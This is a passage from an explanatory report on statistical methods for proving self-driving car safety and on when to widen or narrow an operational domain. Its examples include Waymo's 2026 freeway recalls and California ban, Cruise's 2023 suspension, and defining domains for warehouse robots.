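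*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less from the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and has no view on how to distribute the other 10 percent. The least favourable prior puts that 10 percent just above the human death rate, because a car with that rate would fail the test but could still drive a long way without a death.

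The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, which means multiplying them by about 2.1. Each death-free mile raises the odds only slightly, so this takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The initial 90 percent thus reduces the required driving by over 200 million miles compared with the RAND figure, but it has to be justified by other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the learned software. The need for other evidence is also a reason for Waymo's release review to include more than predicted crash rates.

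The assumption that miles are independent matters too. A car may drive for months without trouble, then make several mistakes in a row in a bad storm. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some doubt about independence. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become even less confident after a long failure-free record, because a run of easy conditions could also explain the record.

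### The latest crash comparison

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates produces useful results much sooner. Waymo's latest comparison, posted in September 2026, covers the 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. The crash counts in the table were calculated from its published percentages. The intervals were calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, on the assumption that the human rate is known.

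| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 95% (85 to 99%) |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Even at the cautious end of each interval, Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

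Human drivers crash more in some places than in others, so Waymo's cars need to be compared with people driving in similar places. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each county where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

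Waymo can't match its driving with human driving by time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison may favor either Waymo or human drivers, depending on how much of Waymo's driving happens then.

The units have to match as well. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the United States has about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the lower national figure would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

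The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The crash reports that companies must file with the federal government include many trivial bumps, so the researchers read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent by the same Poisson method.

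Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The two comparisons cover different periods and kinds of crash, and their benchmarks probably also explain part of the gap. For the IIHS comparison, Teoh and colleagues matched human drivers by urban area, not neighbourhood, so their benchmark includes many people driving in quieter places than central San Francisco.

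Insurance claims support the same conclusion as the crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

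All this is strong evidence about city streets in the places where Waymo drove. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because most of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were of types that are rare on freeways. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. These three types account for nearly two-thirds of all the injury crashes avoided.

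For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48 percent, from 169 to 88. Even if Waymo's cars were as good at avoiding each type of crash on freeways as they are on streets, their overall advantage would be smaller on freeways, because the mix of crashes is different.

### More cars in the same domain

Past driving is most useful for predicting more of the same driving. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast a company can expand a fleet based on its safety record. They estimate how likely the fleet is to complete a given amount of future driving without a mishap, rather than estimating a death rate. They call this *confidence bootstrapping* because a little confidence justifies a small amount of driving, and completing it safely can then justify more driving.

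Let *P* be the probability, judged before the cars start driving, that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never cause a mishap. If it has one, let *x* be the probability that it would still have got through the past record without a mishap. For future driving *k* times as long as the past, the probability of getting through both is *x*ᵏ⁺¹. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance of no future mishap after a clean record:

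(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

Nobody knows *x*, so the cautious choice is the value between 0 and 1 that makes this chance lowest. Spreading the doubt over several values of *x* can't make it any lower.

Take *P* = 0.92 and *k* = 5. If *x* is 0.3, the fault is serious enough that the past record would probably have exposed it, and the chance of no future mishap is 97.5 percent. If *x* is 0.9, the fault is mild enough that it may well stay hidden, and the chance is 97 percent. The chance is lowest, at 95.2 percent, when *x* is about 0.69. A company that starts out 92 percent sure of its system and drives a million miles without a mishap can therefore be about 95 percent sure of driving the next five million without one.

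The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future driving that a clean record supports at a chosen level of confidence. In this example, it is five times the distance already driven. The record adds little confidence about much longer distances. To be 95 percent sure of driving 100 times as far with a clean record, the company would have to be almost 95 percent sure before it started.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a company adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven by time *t* is proportional to *t*². The horizon in calendar time, *h*, then satisfies

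(*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*²

*h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t*

For *k* = 5, *h* is 1.45*t*. After a year without a mishap, the growing fleet would have a horizon of about 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

A sudden expansion sharply shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap, which would support ten more years of operation at the same fleet size. If the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon at or above 15.4 months.

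A regulator can use this to set the pace of growth, but it depends on a believable value for *P*. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars sold to millions of people for use on any road with a few vehicles that do simple jobs on protected sites, such as a heavy truck in an open-cast mine or a self-moving crane in a factory. On a protected site, a simple device that brakes for obstacles might be enough to prevent harm. Engineers could verify it thoroughly, and might then reasonably be 92 percent sure that it has no dangerous fault. The vehicles and their surroundings also change little, so the method could cover the vehicles' whole working life.

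Nobody could be that confident that a mass-market car is perfect, because traffic is too complicated for a simple safety device to handle and makers update the software often. Bishop and colleagues think the method can still help in the first months of testing, when a very small failure rate is nearly as good as none. But even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually cause a crash, and under this method a single crash removes all confidence in the fleet's future safety.

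Waymo falls between the two, since it limits where its cars go but drives among the public. Its record already includes crashes, so a method that requires a record without crashes no longer applies to it.

The result also assumes that future driving resembles past driving. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict performance in winter. "Five times the past" therefore means five times as many miles on the same kinds of road in the same conditions, so the result can justify a larger fleet but not a wider domain.

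### Adding freeways

Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles on city streets and 1 million on freeways, without a serious crash on either. By the 3/*n* rule, its serious-crash rate is at most 0.03 per million miles on city streets and at most 3 per million on freeways.

The company might add the miles together and report a bound of 3/101, or about 0.03 per million, for the whole service. That is valid only if the service keeps the same mix of driving, with about 1 percent of its miles on freeways. If freeways make up 5 percent of the miles after the expansion, the bound becomes

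0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 3 ≈ 0.18 per million miles

This is six times the street figure, even though 95 percent of the driving hasn't changed. Adding two separate bounds is slightly too cautious, because it sets both the street and freeway rates at their upper bounds at once. Bounding the combined rate directly gives 0.15, which is still five times the street figure.

The freeways may be safe, but the company has driven too few miles on them to show it, and more street driving would hardly help. Another 100 million street miles would lower the bound only from 0.18 to 0.16, while one million more freeway miles would lower it to 0.10. Lowering it to 0.06, twice the street figure, would take about 5 million freeway miles in total.

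Companies should therefore report miles separately for each important condition. Even when the total is in the hundreds of millions, most of the uncertainty can come from the condition with the fewest miles. The same arithmetic applies to snow, fog or night driving. Waymo's long record on streets did not rule out the roadworks failures that closed California's freeways to its driverless cars in November 2026.

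Treating freeways as completely new is pessimistic. The same software recognises vehicles and controls the brakes on streets and freeways, and Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles before it sold rides there. But it is hard to decide how much of the street record should count as evidence about freeways.

### Arguing that the new place is no worse

A company can count some of its old driving record if it has good reason to believe its cars will be at least as safe in the new place. Zhao and colleagues consider cars that have driven 69 million miles in City A without a death. With the 90 percent starting confidence described earlier, that is just enough to claim with 95 percent confidence that the cars match human drivers there. The company now wants to make the same claim about City B.

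The answer depends heavily on how sure the company is that City B is no worse. The table's middle column shows the result of Zhao and colleagues' formula before the cars have driven in City B.

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Confidence in the claim before driving there | Death-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | 170 million |

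One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80 percent, City B needs more miles than City A did, even though the company now knows more than when it started. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in City A, from simulation and engineering checks, while the example allows only the comparison with City A as grounds for confidence in City B. A company with direct evidence about City B should use that as well.

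*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several arguments that could justify 99 percent. One relies on testing the system in a place deliberately chosen to be harder than where it will work. The failure rate in any place is the average of the system's failure rates in each type of situation, weighted by how common each type is. If each type is equally difficult in both places, but the difficult types are more common at the test site, the failure rate where the system will work can't be higher than in testing.

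For example, suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake at 2 in every million crowded junctions and 0.1 in every million quiet ones. In a city where 30 percent of junctions are crowded, it makes 0.67 mistakes per million junctions. In a new city where 10 percent are crowded, it makes 0.29. The company can predict that the rate will fall without knowing the rate for each kind of junction, as long as it knows that the new city has a smaller share of crowded junctions, that crowded junctions are harder, and that neither kind is harder in the new city than in the old one.

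This is a good argument for starting in a difficult city, or at least for testing in one. A company that has driven safely in central San Francisco can reasonably claim that its cars will be at least as safe in a quieter city with similar roads and weather. But the argument fails if the new place has a type of situation that the old one lacked. San Francisco has no icy roads, so a record there can't show that the cars would be as safe in Detroit in January. The same problem arises when a company adds freeways to a service that has only driven on city streets.

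Other arguments concern changes to the system. If engineers fix known faults, or add an independent monitor that can only stop the car from doing something dangerous, the new version should be no worse than the old. Miles driven with the old software can then count towards the new version's record. Otherwise, a company that updates its fleet often would have to start that record again with every update. Some doubt always remains, since fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the amount of doubt on how often similar changes have made things worse.

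A longer driving record in the old place doesn't always help. In one set of examples, the company is 95 percent confident that the new place is no worse, and 90 percent confident that the system meets its safety target in each place. Extra miles in the old place increase confidence in the new one until the record reaches roughly 500 million miles, after which they reduce it.

This happens because saying the system will be no less safe in the new place than in the old one is a more demanding claim when the old place looks safer. After billions of safe miles, the system may be extremely well suited to the old place, and nothing the company has said rules out that it is only mediocre in the new one. The cautious calculation gives that possibility increasing weight. To fix this, the company needs either evidence about the new place or a reason why the system could not be excellent in one and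 poor in the other.

### Details missing from the log

These arguments also depend on what the company recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene or let a car continue. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad ask what happens if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

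The missing detail matters only once there is a failure to classify, but then it matters a great deal. In the paper's most extreme example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who considers the type of failure may then need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores the type would need.

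If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make that particular kind of mistake, then seeing it once is strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. No number of later successes can undo that evidence.

An assessor who ignores the types may therefore be far too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible breakdown of the failures and using the lowest result. They also limit their results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

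The numbers are illustrative and count decisions rather than miles, so they don't translate into a crash rate. But the problem applies to any company that widens its domain. If its log doesn't record the type of road or the weather, nobody can later separate freeway miles from street miles or tell whether failures cluster in the rain. In Salako and Muhammad's example, each entry has a label such as "urban, day, dry" and records the type of junction, the speed range and the software version. With this information, a company can calculate a separate bound for each condition.

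### New cities

Waymo's expansion tests how well past driving predicts performance in new places. The company's latest comparison gives separate figures for five areas.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
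| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 to 0.86. The overall reduction has also held up as the service has grown. An earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, compared with 82 percent now, although the benchmark has changed since. These results are the best available evidence that the system's safety carries over from one city to another.

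But Waymo chose these cities and spent months preparing for each one, so the figures don't show how the same software would have performed on its first day in an unfamiliar city.

The evidence from a new city is also limited at first. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so cars no safer than people would have had roughly a 15 percent chance of having none. The figures for all injury crashes are more informative, because Waymo's cars had seven where human drivers would have had about 56, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

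*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, from February 2026, addresses how a driving model can learn to drive in a new city without recordings of local drivers. These experiments could reveal gross weaknesses, such as trouble with an unfamiliar junction layout, before a company sends any cars, but they can't establish a crash rate. A thousand test trips without a crash would show only that the rate is probably below about 3 per thousand trips, while human drivers have about 7 injury crashes per million miles even in San Francisco.

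The five areas also have much in common. Waymo points out that none of them gets appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow.

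## Narrowing the domain after failures

A company learns how accurate its safety predictions were only after it widens the domain. If the cars do worse than expected, it has to decide whether to withdraw them from the new conditions, and later whether to send them back. Waymo faced both decisions more than once in 2026, after opening freeways to customers.

### Which events to count

Crashes are usually too rare to give an early warning. In its two freeway recalls of 2026, Waymo listed 24 cases in which its cars had entered closed lanes or work zones. None led to a collision or an injury, so a company that counted only crashes would have seen nothing wrong. But this doesn't mean such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 10 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would be about an 8 percent chance of no collisions in 24 entries.

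A company therefore has to count dangerous mistakes that happened to do no harm, and compare them with the number it predicted. Suppose it expected two closed-lane entries in its first two million freeway miles. If that prediction was right, it has about a 5 percent chance of seeing five or more, and less than a 2 percent chance of seeing six or more. It could decide beforehand to pause at the sixth. If a mistake could easily kill someone the first time, one case should be enough for a pause. Driving at speed into a lane where people are working on foot is probably such a mistake.

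It helps to set the threshold for narrowing the domain before a failure happens, because afterwards every event has some peculiarity that makes it look like an exception. In November 2026 a Waymo spokesperson called the company's freeway troubles "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A company could also ask how often people make the same mistake. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Comparing the cars with these drivers would help show how serious the problem is, but the comparison would be a weak reason to delay a repair, because every car with the same software has the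 same fault.

### Who can order a pause

At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive. The Safety Board, which also approves new releases, decides whether to issue a recall.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that a product has a safety defect that the manufacturer will fix. The cars don't have to go back to a workshop. Waymo owns all of its recalled vehicles, so it can change their software or operating limits itself. The first remedy is often a narrower domain. When Waymo recalled its cars in spring 2026 for driving into floodwater, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a lasting repair. NHTSA says every affected car had the new limits by 20 April.

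California's DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, including when the company's cars ignore an emergency official's order to leave or avoid an area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Waymo's year on the freeways

The date of the freeway opening comes from CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and the dates from April to June 2026 come from Waymo's amended recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from Potter and two accounts of the second filing, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

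| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeways to some riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six entries into work zones in Phoenix, one on the first date and five on the second |
| From 20 April | The Field Safety Committee reviews them and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
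| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts returning cars to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again; one of its cars tries to pass a police roadblock |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
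| 17 November | The order becomes public, and news outlets report that Waymo has left freeways nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In its filing, Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to its system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

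The April restriction was to last until Waymo had taken operational measures, including better awareness of freeway closures. The filing doesn't give its end date or make clear whether it ever applied in California. The May restriction was to last until the company had found and dealt with the root causes. Cars kept working on ordinary streets throughout, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) noted.

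The June software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The return to freeways seems to have been gradual, since Holt (2026) was still describing its start on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

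The autumn entries came in two groups, and the first eight presumably include three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo's update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that were coned off for construction.

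California's DMV found that driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" to the public, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Its order covers driverless testing as well as the passenger service, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

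Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a repair at the end of November, and that the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV had given no timetable for lifting its ban. At the start of December 2026, Waymo was therefore running its city service but offering no freeway service in any market, although it could still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

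### Inside or outside the domain?

The cars were inside the domain described in Waymo's filing, which does not exclude roadworks. One could object that no domain includes a closed lane, because nobody is supposed to drive there.

The objection is right that the cars ended up outside their domain, but each made its mistake earlier, while still inside it. In Phoenix this happened on the approach to a ramp, and in the Bay Area it presumably happened in an open lane beside the cones. Noticing a closure and staying out of it is an ordinary part of freeway driving, so entering the closures was a failure inside the domain that took the cars out of it. The cars then also failed to recognize that they had left it, since they continued at speed.

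Excluding roadworks from the written domain would have helped only where Waymo knew about a closure beforehand or the car recognised it on arrival. A list of planned closures might have prevented the Phoenix entries. The list would need the correct lane and hour to keep a car out of one closed lane on an otherwise open freeway, and road crews don't always keep to their schedules.

A company that treats work zones as outside the domain will concentrate on routing its cars around them, while one that treats them as inside has to teach the cars to read cones and signs. Waymo tried both approaches in June. The 6 November update seems to have relied more on avoidance, judging by the word "exposure".

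### What the first fix missed

Much of the June fix depended on recognizing work zones, the ability that had failed. The new software slows the car and improves its response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a work zone. A car that mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one gets neither benefit. The emergency-vehicle improvement also would not have applied to the roadblock on Interstate 280, where police were slowing traffic on an open freeway.

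The description of the defect also changed. The June filing is about construction zones, but by November the fault was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, a phrase Wilkins links to the second filing. Crews and police also close lanes for crashes, debris and traffic control, so Waymo may have defined the problem too narrowly at first. That can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo cars entered construction closures on 5 and 9 November, and the first fix was meant to cover those.

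The fix may still have helped. Waymo had more cars in November than in June, and they may have driven many more freeway miles. Outsiders can't tell whether the failure rate fell without the mileage for both periods or, better still, the number of closures the cars encountered.

The quiet summer was weak evidence that the fix had worked. The first cars returned to freeways 14 weeks before 1 October, when the November count begins. Even if there were no entries in that gap, the 13 earlier entries had happened on just three days in about six months of freeway service, or one day with entries every two months. At that rate, the chance of 14 weeks without an entry would be about one in five even without a fix. Treating the 13 entries as independent failures would make the gap seem much stronger evidence, but cars with the same software are likely to fail together when they meet the same cones.

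This clustering also suggests blocking a stretch of freeway for the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters a closed lane there. If the seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure one after another, a quick block could have prevented most of those entries, even before the company fixed the underlying fault.

### Proving that the cars can return

Before it reopens freeways to Waymo, the DMV wants the company to prove that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's account doesn't include a figure for how reliable the system must be.

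Closures are a better measure here than miles, because most freeway miles have no roadworks. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in every thousand closed lanes it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. If a test car meets one closure every 2,000 miles, that would take 6 million miles, or 200 days for a hundred cars each driving 300 miles a day.

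Waymo could test faster by sending its cars to known work sites. The sites would have to vary in layout, lighting and traffic, because repeated passes through the same cones on the same night are not independent tests. If the specialist on board takes over as the car approaches the cones, engineers have to work out in simulation whether the car would have stopped on its own, and should count the case as a failure if they can't tell.

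### The value of a partial withdrawal

Waymo could stop using freeways while still running on other streets, so it lost much less than it would have by closing the service. Riders had fewer fast routes but could still get a taxi. Being able to withdraw from only some roads makes it easier for a company to act on a few incidents, and for a regulator to act without stranding every rider. Waymo also left freeways in three other states, where California's order didn't apply. That decision would have been harder if its only option had been to shut down there.

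A withdrawal of this kind works when the danger depends on a condition that the company can recognise and avoid. Waymo's other recall of 19 November covered cars that had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Police can do this at almost any junction, so Waymo could not avoid the danger by withdrawing from one type of road. It had to correct the software, and Rivers reports that it did so before filing the recall.

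A system that misreads cones and closed lanes on the freeway at 65 mph may also misread them on city streets at 25. Leaving freeways first makes sense because it removes the highest speeds, but the company should also check how its cars handle roadworks in town. Trips that used to go by freeway now pass more junctions and pedestrians, so some of the risk moves to city streets.

A pause that causes little disruption can also encourage a company to try a quick repair and see what happens. Koopman made this kind of criticism in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* in June, before the autumn entries. He counted the freeway case, after the floods and the school buses, as the third in which Waymo had tried a quick fix, seen further incidents and ended up with a recall. In his view, a company that put safety first would have begun an urgent investigation after the first Phoenix entry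 on 11 April, without waiting for the five on 19 April. The importance of that first entry is easier to see in hindsight, and Waymo may have begun looking into it before the committee met. But a car at speed in a work zone is serious enough for Koopman's standard to be reasonable, and a temporary restriction in one city would have caused little disruption.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost much more. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

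On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was partly over whether the company had shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

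The department had fewer options then because it did not yet have the formal power to restrict a permit. It could still ask for voluntary limits, and Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet that August at the department's request. It is also hard to see which restriction would have worked. The car had failed in its response to a crash, and a crash can happen on any street at any hour. A smaller area or a lower speed limit would have reduced the number of crashes without correcting how the car responded to them.

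Trust mattered at least as much, because a regulator that lets a company keep driving on some of its roads has to believe what the company reports about the rest. The DMV doubted Cruise's account of a single crash, so it had little basis for deciding where the cars were still safe. A company that wants its domain narrowed rather than closed therefore has a strong reason to report its failures fully and early.

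### Signs of widening too soon

Every new domain brings some surprises, and a single failure doesn't show that the company was wrong to enter it. A failure is more worrying when it involves something ordinary. Lane closures are routine on freeways, and Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles before it sold rides there. Either its tests included too few closures, or the people on board had been steering around them before anyone could see how the system would respond.

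A failure that recurs after a repair is a worse sign, because it suggests that the company has not understood the cause. It is also a worse sign when police officers have to deal with a failure on the road before the company's own safeguards stop it.

A company can also keep expanding the domain before it knows whether a repair has worked. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, because no others could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall also covered the sixth generation, so Waymo had apparently put the newer system on freeways within five months of recalling the older one for its behaviour there.

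By these signs, the return to freeways in June is harder to defend than the opening in November 2025. In November, Waymo had a long record of supervised freeway driving and may not have known about the weakness. By June it knew, and it began sending cars back nine days after the first of them received the new software. It could have returned in one city, only with the fifth-generation system, and at first only by day if the closures were mostly at night. The autumn entries might still have happened, but with fewer cars.

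## Describing a domain for a learned robot, with warehouses as the first case

Waymo could stop driving on freeways and keep its city service because its domain treated freeways as a separate kind of road. A company that wants the same option for a robot has to describe the robot's working conditions in enough detail that it can remove one and keep the rest. Warehouses and factories are the easiest places to try this, since the owner controls the floor, the stock and who comes in.

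### Why "indoor use" is too vague

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, treat the operational design domain as a useful precedent for robots. They argue that a robot's domain should specify not only its surroundings but also its hardware, tools and payload, the classes of object it handles, the kinds of contact it makes, how close people may come, which tasks it may do and who supervises it. They reject "indoor operation" as a description because it omits conditions that directly affect performance and risk.

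Suppose a robot can move 2 kg cardboard boxes around an empty stockroom. Handing someone a full coffee pot in the canteen is also indoor use, but it adds hot liquid, a weight that shifts as the pot tilts, and a human hand next to the gripper. Under the ISO rule for road domains, a broad category includes everything beneath it, so "indoors" would permit both tasks.

The extra attributes matter for physical reasons. A bag of screws changes shape when a gripper closes on it, unlike a rigid box. A heavier payload is harder to lift and takes the arm longer to stop. The weight an arm can handle also depends on reach, because holding the same load twice as far out doubles the torque on the shoulder.

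A picking robot touches something in every task, so its domain has to state what it may press on and how hard. Driving has no real equivalent, because a car should touch nothing but the road. Instructions are also new compared with driving, and a spoken instruction may come from someone with no authority to give it.

### A new gripper

Suppose a gripper holds a 2 kg box between two rubber pads, each pressing with 25 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the pads can support 2 × 0.6 × 25 = 30 newtons. The box weighs about 20 newtons, so they hold it. If a technician fits smoother pads with a coefficient of 0.3, they can support only 15 newtons, and the box falls. The model's commands are the same in both cases, and an engineer could not have predicted the failure from 100,000 successful picks with the old pads alone.

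Yang and colleagues therefore hold that validation with one gripper, payload, controller or workspace doesn't establish support for another. A new tool can also change the arm's braking distance, the pressure the tool puts on whatever it touches and the view from the robot's cameras. The description should include the cameras too. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an SAE conference panel, gives the example of a model trained on simulated high-definition images that fails on a robot with an 800 × 600 camera.

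When a company changes a robot's gripper, some of the old evidence still applies. The robot's record of reading barcodes and finding its way around the warehouse may still count if the new gripper doesn't block a sensor. The company could also argue that a gripper with the same pads and a firmer hold is no more likely to drop things, but it would need new evidence about whether the gripper crushes them.

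Learned models make it more tempting to change a robot's hardware. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, can control a five-fingered hand with 22 joints as well as simple two-fingered grippers, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The Robot Report noted that DeepMind also says a version running on the robot itself can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. Collecting evidence that the robot is reliable with its new hardware takes longer. To show with 95 percent confidence that it drops fewer than one part in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 picks without a drop, or 500 hours of work at one pick a minute.

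### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car in trouble can usually reduce the danger by parking, but Yang and colleagues argue that robots have no universally safe equivalent. An arm bolted to the floor can often freeze, but a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a 70 kg humanoid loses power with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, it falls with about 600 joules of energy, and someone standing beside it may have only a second to move.

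How a robot can stop safely also depends on what it is holding or touching. A suction gripper drops its box when the pump stops. An arm that has trapped someone's hand against a shelf should let go, because holding still would keep the pressure on. A robot carrying something hot may need to put it down before doing anything else.

The domain therefore needs a fallback for each task, such as lowering the load, backing away or kneeling, and has to reserve the resources that fallback uses. Yang and colleagues want a robot to accept a task only if it has enough power both to finish it and to recover from a failure. Balance, braking and force limits should run on the robot so they still work when the network fails.

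If no fallback can reliably prevent a fall, the company can keep people out of range. For a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, that means a clear circle with a radius of about 2 metres, or more if it is carrying something at arm's length.

### What the industrial standards require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was fully revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the surrounding cell. Whoever assembles the installation must assess and reduce its particular hazards.

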